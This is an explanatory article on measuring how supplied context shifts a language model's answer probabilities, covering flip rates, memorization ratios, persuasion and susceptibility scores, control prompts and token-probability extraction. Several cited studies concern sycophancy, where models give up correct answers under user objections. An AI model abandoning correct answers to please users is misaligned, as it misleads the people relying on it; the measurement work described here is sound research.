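# Measuring how much supplied context sways a language model's answers: persuasion and susceptibility scores

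## What it means for a context to sway an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a chatbot's reply is one of those continuations. The text the model receives usually includes more than a question. A search assistant adds web pages, an office assistant adds internal documents, and a user might add a claim of their own, any of which may change the answer. Persuasion scores and susceptibility scores measure this effect by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the added text, so they can detect changes that don't appear in the reply.

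A large change in the answer can be appropriate, depending on the task. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a summary of a news article, which should follow the article, with a critique of the article's objectivity, which may require knowledge the model acquired in training.

### The distribution behind the printed answer

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the official language of Austria?", a question Nguyen and colleagues also use. This question is the *query*. Given the query alone, the model might assign 0.90 to German, 0.05 to English, 0.03 to French and 0.02 to Tagalog. These numbers are invented and simplified, since an actual model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The answers and their probabilities form the *prior distribution*, which reflects the model's training and the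 wording of the query before the model receives further information.

Now suppose a user puts the sentence "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog" before the query. This sentence is a *context*, meaning a text placed before the query whose effect a researcher wants to measure. Given the context, the model computes new probabilities for the same answers, called the *context-conditional distribution*. The prior gives p(a | q) for each answer a to the query q, and the context-conditional distribution gives p(a | c, q), where c is the context. The researcher measures movement towards a *target answer*, which is usually the answer the context asserts, here Tagalog.

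Suppose that the context lifts Tagalog from 0.02 to 0.32 and that all of the gain comes out of German.

| Answer | Prior distribution (invented) | Context-conditional distribution (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tagalog | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Under greedy decoding, a common way of producing a reply, the software takes the most probable option at each step. The user therefore reads "German" with or without the context, even though the context has made Tagalog sixteen times as probable. The difference matters in practice because many systems draw their replies at random in proportion to the probabilities. With these invented numbers, such a system would reply "Tagalog" to about 2 users in 100 without the context and to about 32 in 100 with it.

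### Counting changed answers

Researchers began by comparing printed answers, which requires only entering text and reading the output, not access to the model's probabilities. The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the model's chosen answer changes when the context is added. If 30 out of 200 answers change, the flip rate is 0.15. Studies still use it. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that the share of initially correct answers overturned by a counterargument ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

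A more specialised count comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, who wanted to know what a model does when a passage contradicts what it learned in training. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another name. In one passage "Germany" became "Taiwan", so that the text had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They then sorted its answers to the altered versions into original answers, substitute answers and everything else. The *memorization ratio* uses two of these counts:

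memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Counting only the cases where the model gave one of the two competing answers, the ratio runs from 0, when it always gave the one in the altered passage, to 1, when it always gave the old one. For T5, a text-generating network current at the time, Longpre and colleagues found a ratio of 29.5 per cent on questions from the model's own training set, but only 1.5 per cent on held-out questions whose answers had not occurred in that set. In their experiments the ratio also rose with model size. These results are for models from 2021 and may not hold for present ones. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, applied the ratio to systems that read many passages at once, and still found 2 to 15 per cent memorization after altering every passage.

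The formula ignores answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. Suppose one model gives 30 original answers, 50 substitutes and 20 others, while another gives 3, 5 and 92. Both have a ratio of 0.375, although the altered passages have disrupted most of the second model's answers. A milder case occurred in the original experiments. A model that could answer only by copying a span from the passage had a memorization ratio close to zero, which looks like faithful reading. Yet on news questions that it had answered correctly before the substitution, it gave some other answer 27 per cent of the time. Some answers are also counted as "other" only because of string matching, since "the astros" does not match "the Houston Astros".

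### What the counts miss

Neither measure captures the context's effect in the Austria example. German is the top answer before and after, so the case adds nothing to the flip rate and counts as one more original answer in the memorization ratio, just as if the context had had no effect. English and French together hold 0.08 of the probability, which leaves 0.92 for German and Tagalog, so Tagalog overtakes German only when it passes 0.46. A rise from 0.02 to any value up to that point doesn't count, while any larger rise counts as one flip, whether Tagalog ends at 0.47 or 0.92.

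This happens with real models too. When Nguyen and colleagues put false statements before 500 queries about official languages, some contexts shifted a good deal of probability towards the asserted language without making it the model's top answer. The 2021 data from Longpre and colleagues suggest the same effect. On training questions where the T5 model kept its original answer, it was less confident with the altered passage than with the unaltered one in 63 per cent of cases. That is a modest majority, and it doesn't show how far confidence fell, but a count of changed answers would have recorded no effect in any of those cases.

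A threshold can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide a probability between two patients competing for treatment. Person B was the slightly weaker candidate on clinical grounds. They then added that Person A had no dependents and Person B was a primary caregiver, and asked again. They counted a flip when the probability for Person B rose from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest average shift towards the caregiver but a flip rate of only 0.19, against 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. Gibson and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's starting probability for Person B was further below 0.5 in some conditions, so even a large shift often failed to bring it above 0.5. The models in this study wrote their probabilities in their answers, but the threshold works the same way on probabilities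 read from a model's internal computation.

The opposite error occurs when two answers are nearly tied. If a model gives 0.51 to one answer and 0.49 to another, a shift of two percentage points is enough to flip its answer. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) describes this effect in models that take both images and text. If m₀ is the margin by which a model favours the affirmative answer before any context is added, the margin after irrelevant text was added was approximately a·m₀ + b, where a and b are constants. The threshold between the two answers therefore moves from m₀ = 0 to m₀ = −b/a. In a hypothetical case where a = 1 and b = −0.5, the text lowers every margin by 0.5, so an answer with a margin of 0.3 drops to −0.2 and flips, while one with a margin of 3 drops to 2.5 and stays the same. In the paper's data, answers with small initial margins flipped most often, across models and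 benchmarks.

A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties the test set contains. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect when a user disagrees with a model's moral verdict. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on cases where the model's own repeated answers had split than on cases where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on ten near-tied cases and 25.5 points over the whole set, so a test with more near-ties would have made the same model look much easier to sway.

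Drawing many replies to the same prompt and using their proportions to estimate the probabilities partly fixes the problem with counting. With enough draws, the rise from 2 to 32 per cent would become visible. But random drawing also produces flips. Under the invented Austria prior, two independent replies to the bare query would differ about 19 per cent of the time. With the Tagalog sentence before the second query, they would differ about 45 per cent of the time, and only the excess over 19 per cent is attributable to the sentence. Huang and Zhang rerun each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the flips that still occur. This correction can be large, since these flips reached 26 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 in some conditions.

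Huang and Zhang also object that a single flip rate does not distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that gives up a right answer under pressure. The objection is sound, but measuring probabilities instead of flips does not resolve it. The target answer's probability can rise by 0.30 whether the target is true or false, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing which answer is correct. *Who Flips?* avoids the ambiguity by counting only answers that were correct to begin with.

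Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, raise two further criticisms of the memorization ratio and its relatives. The ratio summarises a model's general reliance on memorised knowledge in one figure, so it does not show which contexts had a strong effect or which subjects the model was hard to sway on. It also requires the context to conflict with the model's prior. A context that correctly states that Austria's official language is German might raise the probability of "German" from 0.90 to 0.98 (again, invented numbers). The ratio would miss this change in the distribution because there is no substitute answer to count.

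### How strong is the context, and how movable is the answer?

Probability-based scores distinguish two quantities that a single count combines. A *persuasion score* measures how far one context moves the answer to one query. Du and colleagues define it by how far the context-conditional distribution departs from a reference distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues by how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen target. A *susceptibility score* averages over many contexts to measure how easily the answer to one query moves at all. Researchers can average this score again over a set of queries.

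A context can have a high persuasion score on a query with low susceptibility. For example, the instruction to pretend that Austria speaks Tagalog might have a large effect on an answer while dozens of other sentences about Austria have almost none. A context's persuasion score also depends on the query. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. The hug should change the answer little, because the training data is full of their enmity. If the names are changed to Susie and Alia, about whom the model has no strong expectation, the hug should largely decide the answer.

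Here the model is the one being persuaded. Most research on language models and persuasion concerns the opposite case, in which the model does the persuading, as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes AI systems as persuaders, as "persuadees" and as judges of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which sets chatbots against elite human debaters, studies AI as a persuader. So does *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which runs nine published tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models. In several of those tests the listener is also a language model, but the score still rates the model that makes the argument. Du and colleagues' persuasion score rates the text, which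 may come from a person, a web page or a template. "Persuaded" means only that the model's probabilities changed, not that the model believes anything. An instruction to pretend can change them as well as evidence can.

A researcher chooses queries, contexts and a comparison prompt, runs the model on each query with and without each context, and records the probabilities of the answers. A formula then turns each pair of distributions into a score for one context on one query. Averaging over contexts gives a score for the query, and averaging over queries gives one for the set. Before drawing conclusions about the model from a high or low score, the researcher checks whether the scores stay similar under rewording and with new samples of contexts, and whether they agree with other measures of the same thing.

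## Choosing the questions, the contexts and the comparison prompt

### Questions

Testing whether a context can overturn what a model has learned requires questions that the model answers correctly on its own. Longpre and colleagues filtered their questions in a similar way. The filter discards many of the questions on which the model is unsure, so the scores don't apply to those questions. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps wrong answers too, and sorts its cases by whether the context pushes a correct answer towards a wrong one, a wrong answer towards the correct one, or one wrong answer towards another.

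Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to ask about things that don't exist. Du and colleagues worked with 122 relations, such as a country and its capital. For each relation they took 50 real entities from YAGO, a database of facts, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more of the same kind. For example, the singer Adele is real and Udo König is invented. A model has no memorised facts about Udo König for a context to displace, but its prior may still favour some answers, since the name alone may make answers associated with Germany more likely. Real entities are still needed to measure how strongly memorised knowledge makes an answer resist change. In the model they examined most closely, Du and colleagues found that context changed answers less when the entities were common in the training data.

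The model has to supply its own answer to an *open query* ("What is the official language of Austria?"), but answers a *closed query* with yes or no ("Is German the official language of Austria?"). Closed queries are easier to score because only two answers count. But a context that gives the language as Tagalog and one that gives it as French both push the closed query's answer towards "no", so only the open query shows which language became more likely. Results from open queries depend more on wording. As Du and colleagues point out, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Slovenia is" has more plausible continuations than a question followed by "A:". They wrote two open and two closed versions of every query.

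### Contexts

The simplest context is a bare assertion, such as "The official language of Austria is Tagalog". Templates make such sentences easy to produce in large numbers. Du and colleagues generated 600 for each relation, divided equally among plain assertions, emphatic ones beginning with "Definitely", and negated ones ("The capital of Slovenia is not…"). On yes-or-no questions, the emphatic assertions moved answers more than the plain ones.

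Arguments and evidence give the model a reason to change its answer, but they need careful wording. One context from Nguyen and colleagues reports a surprising census in which Tagalog is the most commonly spoken language in Austria. A model that still gives "German" as the official language may be reasoning soundly, because a country's most widely spoken language need not be its official one. If the context is instead an instruction, such as "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog", a large change in the answer shows that the model complied with a request. An average over both instructions and evidence is therefore hard to interpret.

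Irrelevant contexts provide a low baseline for persuasion scores. Du and colleagues called a context relevant if it mentioned the entity in the query. Each entity appeared in 6 of the 600 contexts, so the other 594 served as its irrelevant contexts. Depending on the model, relevant contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores than irrelevant ones for 95 to 100 per cent of open queries and 83 to 100 per cent of closed ones. Both groups came from the same templates, so differences in length or style are unlikely to explain the result.

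The set should also contain contexts that agree with the prior. If every context contradicts it, a researcher can't tell a model that follows what the text asserts from one that becomes less certain whenever text precedes the query, because the probability of German falls in both cases. A context stating that Austria's official language is German would distinguish them, because it should make the first model more confident in German and the second less confident.

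However, a context that agrees with the model's existing answer has less room to raise that answer's probability. In the invented Austria example, German starts at 0.90 and can gain at most 0.10, while Tagalog starts at 0.02 and can gain up to 0.98. A small rise for German therefore doesn't show that the sentence was weak.

### The comparison prompt

The usual comparison prompt is the query with no context, which gives the prior distribution. This removes the model's starting preference as a confound, so a context's score doesn't include probability that the target answer already had. It also takes little compute, because one run of the bare query serves for every context. Its weakness is that the two prompts differ in length, layout and content all at once.

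A second option is a control text on a neutral subject, matched to the context in length or, in a conversation, in number of turns. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), for example, gave AI agents neutral exchanges. Such a control removes the effect of length and of having other text before the query. Its own content can also affect the answer, so it is safer to use several control texts.

The third option, a restatement of the model's earlier answer, suits conversations in which the model answers once before it sees the context. The reminder itself might affect the second answer. Wang and Koch (2026) isolated this effect in *Beyond Sycophancy* with trials that restated the earlier answer without adding an argument. A researcher can also skip the comparison prompt and use the model's average answer distribution over many contexts as the reference.

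The right comparison prompt depends on the claim. The bare query is appropriate for measuring what happens when a search assistant adds a particular web page, because the page's length is part of what the assistant adds. A matched control is needed to show that the page's *argument* changed the answer.

### Does irrelevant text move answers?

A matched control is worth the extra runs only if irrelevant text changes the model's answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, using five open models with about 8 to 22 billion parameters. They took 360 sentence templates that mention two people without stating their gender, and replaced a pronoun with a blank, as in "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." They had each model fill each blank many times with a masculine or feminine pronoun, and used the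 share of feminine answers as the probability of a feminine pronoun.

They then put one of four sentences before the template. Two gave the technician's gender, with "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair" and the same sentence with "he". The other two, "The sky is blue" and "North is south", were unrelated. None gives the customer's gender, so in principle none should affect the answer.

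All four had some effect. The unrelated sentences shifted the overall pattern of answers slightly, and the pronoun sentences shifted it much more. Kumar and colleagues also measured the change for each template by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Averaged over templates, the pronoun sentences caused a larger departure from the bare prompt than the unrelated ones in four of the five models, all but Llama 3.1 8B. With a model like that, a researcher who compares a context only with the bare prompt could attribute to it an effect that "The sky is blue" also produces.

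The added sentences also changed what the test appeared to show about bias. On the bare prompt, four models' pronoun choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. When a sentence containing a pronoun was added, these correlations weakened, and most disappeared.

One explanation is that the models repeat the last pronoun they saw. To test this, Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of sentences in both orders. They checked whether the dependence between the two pronouns changed by more than changes in each pronoun's frequency could explain. It did in 19 per cent of the 180 pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and 52 per cent for Phi-4, with the other models in between. They argue that in those cases no fixed correction can remove the effect of the added sentence, and each context needs its own test.

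The study's comprehension check weakens part of this evidence. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models which of the two people the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45 to 74 per cent. If a model takes the blank to mean the technician, repeating the technician's pronoun is reasonable, so some of the effect may come from misreading the sentence. The unrelated sentences avoid this problem, but at three or four words they are much shorter than the pronoun sentences, so comparing the two kinds mixes the effect of relevance with that of length. The tightest control is the pair of sentences that differ only in "she" and "he". The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know whether people would ignore the added sentences.

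The order of the answer options also matters. On the bare prompt, whether "she" or "he" came first in the list generally predicted the model's choice better than the stereotype ratings did. Kumar and colleagues used each order in half of their runs, which is a sensible precaution for any query that lists its options.

### When length gets the credit

Suppose a researcher writes a 150-word paragraph arguing that Austria has adopted Tagalog as its official language, and puts it before the query. The probability of the answer "Tagalog" rises from 0.02 to 0.32. The argument may not account for all of this 0.30 increase, because the paragraph also made the prompt 150 words longer and mentioned Tagalog several times. Two further prompts would show how much these changes matter.

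| Text before the query | Probability of Tagalog (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| 150 words on Alpine geology | 0.10 |
| 150 words on Tagalog, with no claim about Austria | 0.21 |
| 150-word argument that Austria has adopted Tagalog | 0.32 |

With these numbers, a text that has nothing to do with languages produces 0.08 of the rise, and mentioning Tagalog adds another 0.11. The argument accounts for the remaining 0.11, just over a third of the effect the researcher reported.

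The control for mentions is necessary because a word can have an effect regardless of what the sentence states. Kassner and Schütze (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that sentences denying an answer could push BERT, an early language model, towards that answer. Subtracting one row from the next assumes that the effects are additive, which may not hold, so the researcher should report all four probabilities as well as the differences.

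### Repeating the context

A researcher can also vary a context's strength, most simply by repeating it. Hu and colleagues tested whether each repetition moves a model's answer further towards the context until the answer matches it. They used six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a question, then an assertion such as "'Five' is true" repeated up to 1,000 times, then a cue for the answer. Because the assertion came after the question, the results may not apply exactly to contexts placed before the question.

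Hu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the answer distributions at different numbers of repetitions and found that it levelled off. Most layers inside the models had also settled by 1,000 repetitions: at least 87 per cent in every model and main dataset, with a tolerance of a tenth of the total shift. With a tolerance of a hundredth, the figure ranged from 34 to 95 per cent, so some small movement continued.

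The explanation lies in attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier positions in the text. Its output is a weighted average:

output = Σ exp(sₜ)·vₜ ÷ Σ exp(sₜ)

Here vₜ is the information at position t, and sₜ determines how much weight that position receives. Each extra copy of the assertion adds to both sums. After many copies, both grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies, so their ratio approaches a fixed value. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds through all the layers, so the answer probabilities also approach a limit. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding word order that depends only on the distance between positions.

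Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the query, but in their proof the question's own words make up a vanishing share of both sums as the copies accumulate. Taken literally, this means the limit depends on the question only through the repeated assertion and the answer cue. The evidence that different questions behave differently therefore comes mainly from the experiments, where the number of copies is finite and the question's own words may still affect the answer.

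In those experiments, some answers flipped almost immediately, others flipped only after many repetitions, and some never flipped. Hu and colleagues track the *logit gap*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the asserted answer's probability to the original answer's probability. When the gap is positive, the asserted answer is more likely than the original. In the invented Austria example, the gap between Tagalog and German is −3.8 without the context and −0.6 with it. Suppose further repetition brings the gap to −0.4, where it settles, and the combined probability of English and French stays at 0.08. Tagalog would end at about 0.37, and German would remain the top answer however often the sentence appeared. If the gap settled at +0.5 instead, Tagalog would overtake German and end at about 0.57.

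Whether a repeated assertion changes an answer depends on the model as well as the question, and correct answers can change too. Hu and colleagues estimated the limiting gap from the model's internal state and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. At 1,000 repetitions, their predictions were right, averaged across models, in 80 per cent of cases where the assertion pushed a correct answer towards a wrong one, 82 per cent where it pushed a wrong answer towards the correct one, and 86 per cent where it pushed one wrong answer towards another.

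A test that includes only one copy of a context would count an answer as resistant even if more copies would change it. Testing different numbers of copies avoids this, but each added copy also lengthens the prompt, so the matched control should repeat a neutral sentence of the same length as the context the same number of times.

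## Reading the answer probabilities off the model

The Austria example gives each of four answers a probability, but a language model computes probabilities only for the next token. A researcher therefore has to convert token probabilities into answer probabilities. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change the score.

### The next token

The method that needs the least computation uses only the probabilities of the next token. The researcher ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", runs the model once, and looks up the probability of each candidate answer's first token. One run covers all the candidates, so testing 500 queries with and without one context each takes only 1,000 runs. Du and colleagues used first-token probabilities for their persuasion score. In the experiment on official languages, Nguyen and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a possible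 answer, which amounts to the same method.

Scoring each answer by the probability of its first token can't separate answers that begin with the same token. "Austrian German" and "Austrian Sign Language" may both start with the token "Austrian". If a context moves probability from one to the other, the probability of "Austrian" stays the same and the context appears to have no effect.

Spaces cause a different problem, because Llama 3.1's vocabulary has separate tokens for "D" with and without a space before it, and researchers disagree about which to look up after "Answer:". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two choices on 15 models. Looking up the letter with its space raised accuracy by as much as 11 per cent, for Qwen 2.5 72B on one common-sense test. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, no model gained more than 2.5 percentage points, but the top-ranked model still changed. A persuasion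 score compares two prompts, so using the same token in both removes part of the problem. Adding the probabilities of both tokens is safer, because a context could also shift probability from one token to the other.

The most serious failure occurs when the model's reply doesn't begin with the answer. A chat model may start with "Sure", or refuse. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 opinion questions with lettered options, presenting each question in ten option orders. They compared the letter most probable as the first token to the option chosen in the written reply. The two disagreed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, but not all. On MMLU, where models have less reason to refuse, the disagreement still ranged from 9.0 to 51.4 per cent.

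They also found that when the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A context that contains an answer label could therefore get a high persuasion score without much effect on the answers users read. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the prompt was altered, except in the one model where the two usually agreed. These models are old, and the two kinds of answer disagreed less in the larger ones, so the problem may be smaller now. A researcher can check by generating written replies to a sample of the prompts.

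A context can also change how the reply opens. Suppose the four languages have a combined next-token probability of 0.95 on the bare query. If a news article placed before the query makes the model likely to begin "According to the article", that total might fall to 0.05. Many researchers rescale the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, which hides the drop and leaves a distribution that describes only 1 reply in 20. Reporting the total before rescaling would reveal the drop. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) discusses another remedy, supplying the opening words, such as "My answer is", and reading the token after them. This skips the preamble, but it may also suppress a refusal that a user would have seen.

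### The whole answer

Scoring each answer as a complete string solves the problem of shared first tokens. The researcher appends a candidate answer to the prompt and reads the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer y with tokens y₁ to y_L after a prompt x, the log-likelihood is:

ℓ(y) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Rescaling over the listed answers gives the answer distribution:

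q(y) = exp ℓ(y) ÷ Σ exp ℓ(y′)

The sum in the second formula runs over every answer y′ on the list. Each answer needs its own run, although the runs can share the computation for the prompt. Longer answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them, so "German" gets less because some goes to "the German language".

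In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used this method to test whether text that gives no reason to change a decision changes it anyway. They placed a passage in a message before the task and compared the result with that for the task alone. The candidate answers were "(A)" and "(B)", which were two or three tokens long depending on the model. Both begin with a bracket, so their first tokens might have been the same. They averaged over both orders of the options and used five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

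In one task, the models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The added reviews discussed only things like packaging, so the right choice stayed the same. Reviews praising the wrong product raised its probability by 19.2 percentage points, and reviews criticising the product still raised that probability by 17.1 points. Most of the effect therefore came from mentioning the product, which a control for mentions is meant to detect.

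Another experiment used real Reddit posts about housing, energy and working arrangements. Replacing a post with one that took the opposite view changed the probability of a choice by 55.5 points for housing, 39.9 for energy and 27.8 for work. For the work questions, the measured effect of a post depended on the comparison prompt. Neutral text about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 16.6. Posts in favour of remote work therefore had a smaller effect when compared with this neutral text than with the bare task, and posts in favour of the office had a larger one. The gap between the two kinds of post was the same with either comparison.

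Zheng and colleagues also placed accounts of everyday activities before true and false claims about wind energy. Acceptance rose by 14.2 points more for the false claims than for the true ones. They take this as evidence against a general shift towards answering "accept", but note that the models already accepted about 89 per cent of the true claims. Acceptance of those could have risen by at most about 11 points, which weakens the comparison.

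Zheng and colleagues measured the largest average shift relative to the task alone by counting sampled choices rather than using likelihoods. After reading accounts of failures in other organisations, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious of two actions 49.9 points less often. That experiment included three closed models and drew ten choices per prompt. In both kinds of experiment, the models could choose only between two labels, so the results don't show how often a model would have refused or answered that neither option was right.

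### Answers that don't overlap

Rescaling over a list also goes wrong when one answer is the beginning of another. The likelihood of "German" includes every reply that continues as "German and Slovene", so a list with both answers counts some replies twice. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by defining their distributions over a *prefix-free cover*, a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another and every text begins with one of them. (Strictly, the text must be long enough, since an empty text begins with none of them.) Each reply then begins with exactly one string, so the probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling.

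The researcher builds such a set by following each answer token by token and adding an entry for every way a reply can diverge from it. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a reply begins with "Austrian" with probability 0.10. After "Austrian", the next token is "German" with probability 0.70 or "Sign" with probability 0.20, and "Language" follows "Sign" with probability 0.90.

| The reply begins with | Calculation | Probability (invented) |
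|---|---|---|
| Austrian German | 0.10 × 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Austrian Sign Language | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Austrian Sign, then any other token | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Austrian, then any other token | 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Any other first token | 1 − 0.10 | 0.900 |

Rescaling the likelihoods over the two named answers would give about 0.80 and 0.20, but together these answers make up less than 9 per cent of replies.

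The table assumes that each text corresponds to one sequence of tokens, but a model can usually spell the same word in several ways, for example as "Tagalog" or as "Tag" followed by "alog". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds the shortest token sequences whose text begins with a given string, called a prefix-free cover, and adds up their probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for answers of several tokens. The result doesn't depend on how the tokeniser divides words, but the researcher has to score many more sequences. Because the algorithm matches the beginning of the text and not its meaning, it counts "German" and "It is German" separately unless the researcher lists both and adds their probabilities.

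### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

To handle differences in wording, the researcher can sample many answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share as its probability. This requires no list of answers in advance and captures preambles and refusals.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, built a persuasion score on this idea because they considered Du and colleagues' score too dependent on the first token. Their *coherent persuasion score* takes four steps:

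1. The model writes ten answers to the query alone and ten to the query with the context.
2. A second model groups the answers within each set. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. For each answer, the researcher averages the model's next-token distributions over all of the answer's tokens, then averages these over the answers in a group. Every group now has one distribution over the vocabulary.
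4. The researcher computes the KL divergence for every pair made up of one group from each set, and takes the plain average.

With R groups for the bare query and U groups for the query with the context, the formula is:

score = (1 ÷ RU) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

Because of the third step, the score compares average token distributions, which also reflect small words and punctuation, rather than distributions over answers. It also needs the full next-token distributions, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only text.

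The formula has a more serious fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose the answers are always "German" or "Tagalog", and that the German group has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens while the Tagalog group has 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence is 1.76 between the two groups, in either direction, and 0 between a group and itself.

| Answers to the bare query | Answers with the context | Score |
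|---|---|---|
| 9 German, 1 Tagalog | 9 German, 1 Tagalog | 0.88 |
| 9 German, 1 Tagalog | 1 German, 9 Tagalog | 0.88 |
| 9 German, 1 Tagalog | 10 Tagalog | 0.88 |
| 10 German | 10 Tagalog | 1.76 |

In the first row the context changes nothing, yet the score is well above zero because the average includes the pairs that match German with Tagalog. In the second row the context reverses the model's preference, yet the score is the same because the formula ignores how many answers each group contains. Weighting the pairs by group size wouldn't fix this, since identical sets would still score above zero. It is sounder to group all twenty answers together and compare each group's share in the two sets, so that identical sets score zero. Some difference will remain by chance, as with flips, and comparing the first bare-query batch with a second one shows how large it is.

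Marjanović and colleagues collected 5,689 questions: 2,500 about facts that had stayed the same in the Wikidata database, 2,495 about facts that its editors had changed repeatedly, and 694 about facts disputed between Wikipedia editors. Each question came with two passages supporting different answers, making 11,378 cases. For the stable and changing facts, one passage was from Wikipedia and the other was the same passage with the answer replaced. The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters.

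Stable facts had the highest average score in every model. For Llama 2 the averages were 6.87 for stable facts, 6.59 for changing ones and 5.60 for disputed ones. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the facts most in need of updating are the hardest to update through context. Their count of changed answers, which doesn't use the score, supports this. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78 per cent of cases for stable facts, 64 per cent for disputed ones and 61 per cent for changing ones. But in all three models, the count and the score give different answers on whether disputed or changing facts are harder to update.

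Comparisons between models are less reliable. Llama 2 had the highest scores and also the most varied answers, and the formula gives varied answers a higher score even when the context has no effect. Within Llama 2's results on changing facts, however, the score had almost no correlation with how varied the answers were when the query had no context, so this flaw may have had little effect on comparisons between questions for the same model.

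### When the interface returns only the top tokens

These methods need the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell models through an API often restrict. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, OpenAI's API returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o as of September 2025, but the APIs for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not. All of these models now have successors, and providers change their APIs, so researchers have to check the documentation for the exact model version.

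The 20 most likely tokens usually hold most of the probability. *HALT* (2026) reports a share of 95 to 99.7 per cent across 12 models. A particular answer can still be missing from the tokens a model returns. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that even 200 returned tokens included every option letter for only 78.6 per cent of questions, although the missing letters had very little probability.

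The researcher then has to choose a probability for the missing answer. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to persuade another. After each turn, they asked the listener yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the listener's top 20 tokens and subtracted the probability of "no" from that of "yes", which gives a value between −1 and 1. If either word was missing from the top 20, they set its log-probability to −15, a probability of about 0.0000003.

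They then recomputed 309 of these values from the full vocabulary. The two versions correlated at 0.98 or higher and had the same sign in 97.4 per cent of cases. The disagreements were concentrated in the tenth of cases where the listener was undecided. The average difference was 0.305 in those cases and 0.005 elsewhere. The cut-off can't explain a difference of 0.305, because a token outside the top 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, or 0.048, and replacing that probability with almost zero can't change the result by more than 0.048. Something else must have differed between the two set-ups, which used different software. A context is most likely to change the answer when the listener is undecided, so a persuasion study should run the same check.

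The floor's effect depends on the score. Suppose Tagalog is missing from the top 20 on the bare query and has a probability of 0.32 with the context. If its true probability on the bare query was 0.001, the increase rounds to 0.32 with either the true value or the floor. But the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 5.8 with the true value and 13.9 with the floor. Any score that uses logarithms, including KL divergence, can therefore depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of floor.

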